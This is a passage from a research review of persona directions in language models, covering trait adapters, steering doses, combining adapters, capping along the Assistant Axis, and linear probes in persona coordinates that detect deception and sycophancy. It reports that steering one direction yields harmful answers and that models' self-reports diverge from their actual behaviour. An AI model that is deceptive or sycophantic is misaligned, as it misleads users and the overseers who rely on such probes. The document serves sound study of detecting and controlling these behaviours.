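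PC1 in that project ran from steady and careful to sloppy and unintelligent. At a dose of 4 towards its undesirable end, four of 32 answers (12.5 per cent) were coherent but harmful in the judge's view, compared with none for the control. Coherence collapsed at a dose of 8 along PC1 but only at 32 along the control, so the direction clearly mattered. None of the five rotated factors had the same effect. The judge flagged equally many answers for one of them, but the researchers read those answers and found them closer to manic than malicious. All these percentages are based on few answers.

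This complicates the case against the good–bad axis, which rotation had largely split among other factors. An axis that disappears under rotation is still a mixture of the rotated factors, and a large push along the mixture can have an effect that a push along any single factor does not. The experiment supports PC1 as a useful direction for producing one kind of failure, but not as the only correct axis for describing traits.

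### Doses and mixtures

For the 134 later adapters, the researchers measured how far each factor moved the judge's scores and whether it moved other scales. The table uses a strength equal to one adapter. Selectivity, taken from *Behaviour* in Personality in weight space, is the movement in the factor's own scale divided by the average movement in the other four.

| Factor | Scale that moved most | Change when subtracted | Change when added | Selectivity |
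|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | agreeableness | −2.1 | +1.5 | 10.1 |
| Competence | conscientiousness | −3.5 | +0.7 | 2.8 |
| Fearful withdrawal (positive end calm) | emotional stability | −1.9 | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| Arousal | extraversion | −0.6 | +1.5 | 4.4 |
| Imagination | intellect | −2.1 | +1.1 | 4.2 |

The result for warmth is very clean, but fearful withdrawal moved every scale about equally. Its rotation away from the human axes does not fully explain this. A factor exactly halfway between extraversion and emotional stability would ideally move those two scales equally and leave the other three unchanged, which would still give a selectivity of 4. This result is a reason to doubt that fearful withdrawal is a unit of the model's behaviour, however well it replicates in the weights.

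Some of the uneven effects in the two directions can be explained more simply by the model's starting score. Unmodified Qwen already scored 5.7 out of 7 for conscientiousness, so its score had much more room to fall than to rise.

*Persona Cartography* (2026), published in July, had given a more optimistic account of trait adapters. It trained ten on Llama 3.1 8B, one to amplify and one to suppress each of the Big Five. Each adapter moved its own trait more than the others, usually with little harm to the model's abilities, though the traits were not fully independent. Multiplying an adapter by a number scaled or reversed its trait, and adapters could be added together, which *Persona Cartography* calls LoRA arithmetic. (LoRA is the standard method for training small adapters.)

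The September project trained its own versions from the same ten trait descriptions. All ten moved their trait in the right direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. Combining directions worked less well. The researchers steered along ten combinations of Big Five directions and compared each result with the sum of the separate effects. The typical error was 53 per cent of the predicted change, or 2.5 times the noise in the judge's scores. The predictions were roughly right when the directions in a combination reinforced one another, but not when they opposed one another.

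The two projects do not flatly contradict each other, because the claim that adapters can be combined is weaker than the claim that the result can be predicted. But given the errors, knowing a character's coordinates on five axes of persona space, and the effect of each axis alone, isn't enough to predict how the character will behave. The additivity of side effects that Feng and colleagues reported (see the section on rotation) may hold only for particular traits and doses.

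### Directions that data and training share

An axis might matter to training even if it is an imperfect control for behaviour. Let u be a direction in the weights and p(y | q) the probability of answer y to question q. The slope

d/dα log p(y | q), with weights W + αu, at α = 0

measures whether a small step along u would make the answer more likely. The September researchers calculated this slope for 40 answer pairs from each trait and for all 134 adapters. Every trait's data scored highest on its own adapter.

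That perfect score was almost guaranteed, since training had built each adapter by following such slopes on the same data. The runners-up are more informative, because 42 per cent of them belonged to the same end of the same Big Five trait, compared with 12 per cent expected by chance. The researchers then selected training data by its score for one of three directions, and new adapters moved towards the intended direction more than towards the other two. This training lasted only 16 steps, and the researchers measured only position in the weights, not behaviour.

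Centring removes one of the most effective directions in the project, which was shared by all the adapters from a second stage of training. In that stage, the adapters learned from transcripts of the model reflecting and conversing in character. The shared direction accounted for about 15 per cent of each adapter's squared length. Steering unmodified Qwen along it raised the share of first-person answers in character from 0 to 46 per cent. Qwen stopped offering the user options for a message and began describing its own feelings. A mixture in which half the adapters had their signs reversed, so that the shared part cancelled out, had no such effect.

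The mean direction, which centred PCA ignores, can determine whether the model speaks as a character at all. Researchers looking for the axes a model uses should therefore test the mean as well as the components.

### Steering and capping along the Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is a direction of this kind, since it compares the default persona with the average of many personas. Lu and colleagues found that steering towards the Assistant made models more resistant to prompts that use a role to draw out harmful behaviour, while steering away made them more willing to present themselves as someone else. Capping, which intervenes only when activations move too far from the Assistant, reduced harmful answers and drift during conversations, with little loss of ability.

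These outcomes are good evidence that the contrast vector affects behaviour. PC1, the direction of greatest variance, restrained harm less well than the contrast vector.

What the intervention controls is less clear, because the axis may partly reflect prose style. A researcher could test this by building a direction from plain and theatrical answers by the same default Assistant, capping the model's activations along it by the same amount, and comparing the results. If capping style prevented harm just as well, the part of the axis that prevents harm would be better described as style than as closeness to the Assistant.

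Steering can also fail along a direction that predicts a trait well. *The Steerable Self* compares methods for controlling the Big Five traits in small Llama models. Adding a trait vector to the activations gave the most consistent results for both increasing and decreasing a trait, and raised the judge's scores by about 25 per cent at the best layer. Steering along the direction of a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict the trait, was unreliable.

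### Probes built on persona components

A direction can help detect a behaviour if it carries information about that behaviour, whether or not the model uses it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (May 2026) tested whether persona components help a probe detect deception and sycophancy in unfamiliar data. A probe trained on one dataset often learns that dataset's topic or format and fails on another. The researchers gave their probes only an activation's positions on the first three persona components, instead of all its coordinates, and tested them on five deception and five sycophancy datasets.

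The restricted probes did better than ordinary ones on most combinations of training and test datasets, especially where ordinary probes transferred poorly. They sometimes did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset, as expected if ordinary probes exploit that dataset's quirks. A set of components derived from deceptive and sycophantic personas combined also helped across the two behaviours.

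Any reduction to a few dimensions might have this benefit, because a probe with fewer dimensions can learn fewer quirks. The researchers therefore compared their probes with probes that used random subspaces or principal components of the datasets themselves. These are the right controls because they separate the benefit of using personas from the benefit of having few dimensions or high-variance ones.

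But the result is stronger evidence for the subspace than for any particular axes within it. The probes were logistic regressions with a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. Rotating the three axes rotates the coefficients but changes neither that sum nor the predictions, so a probe given any other three perpendicular axes for the same subspace would have worked exactly as well.

The tests that used PC1 alone do depend on an axis. Without any training on the datasets, PC1 and the difference between harmful and harmless personas were the most consistent detectors. The researchers had picked personas that differed in exactly the behaviours being tested, so this result is evidence that they chose the personas well rather than that PCA finds natural axes. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred poorly between them. The paper does not establish whether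 these groups correspond to distinct persona states or result from how the researchers built the axis.

### Saying and doing

Every causal test also needs a measure of behaviour, and a model's self-reports can be a poor one. Kocielnik and colleagues found that self-reported and actual risk-taking correspond to largely separate directions in a model's activations. A researcher could therefore steer a model along an axis until it describes itself as a risk-taker, and name that axis "risk-taking", even though the steering hardly changed the risks the model takes.

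The adapters show a similar split. The September researchers gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to the adapters for Goldberg's 100 markers and compared the scores with the judge's ratings of open-ended answers. The correlations were 0.40 for extraversion, 0.32 for conscientiousness, 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. Neuroticism on the questionnaire correlated −0.23 with rated emotional stability, which is weak agreement because the two scales run in opposite directions.

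Much of the trouble came from the models' tendency to agree with questionnaire items. Unmodified Qwen's average answer was 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 before reverse-scoring, and an adapter's tendency to agree predicted its neuroticism score at 0.72. Results were much better on TRAIT, a test whose 1,600 items describe concrete situations. There, adapters for the two ends of each trait differed in the right direction for all five traits. An adapter's agreeableness score on TRAIT correlated 0.82 with its position on the warmth factor, so the factor predicts which responses the model prefers in a situation, even though it barely shows up on the ordinary questionnaire.
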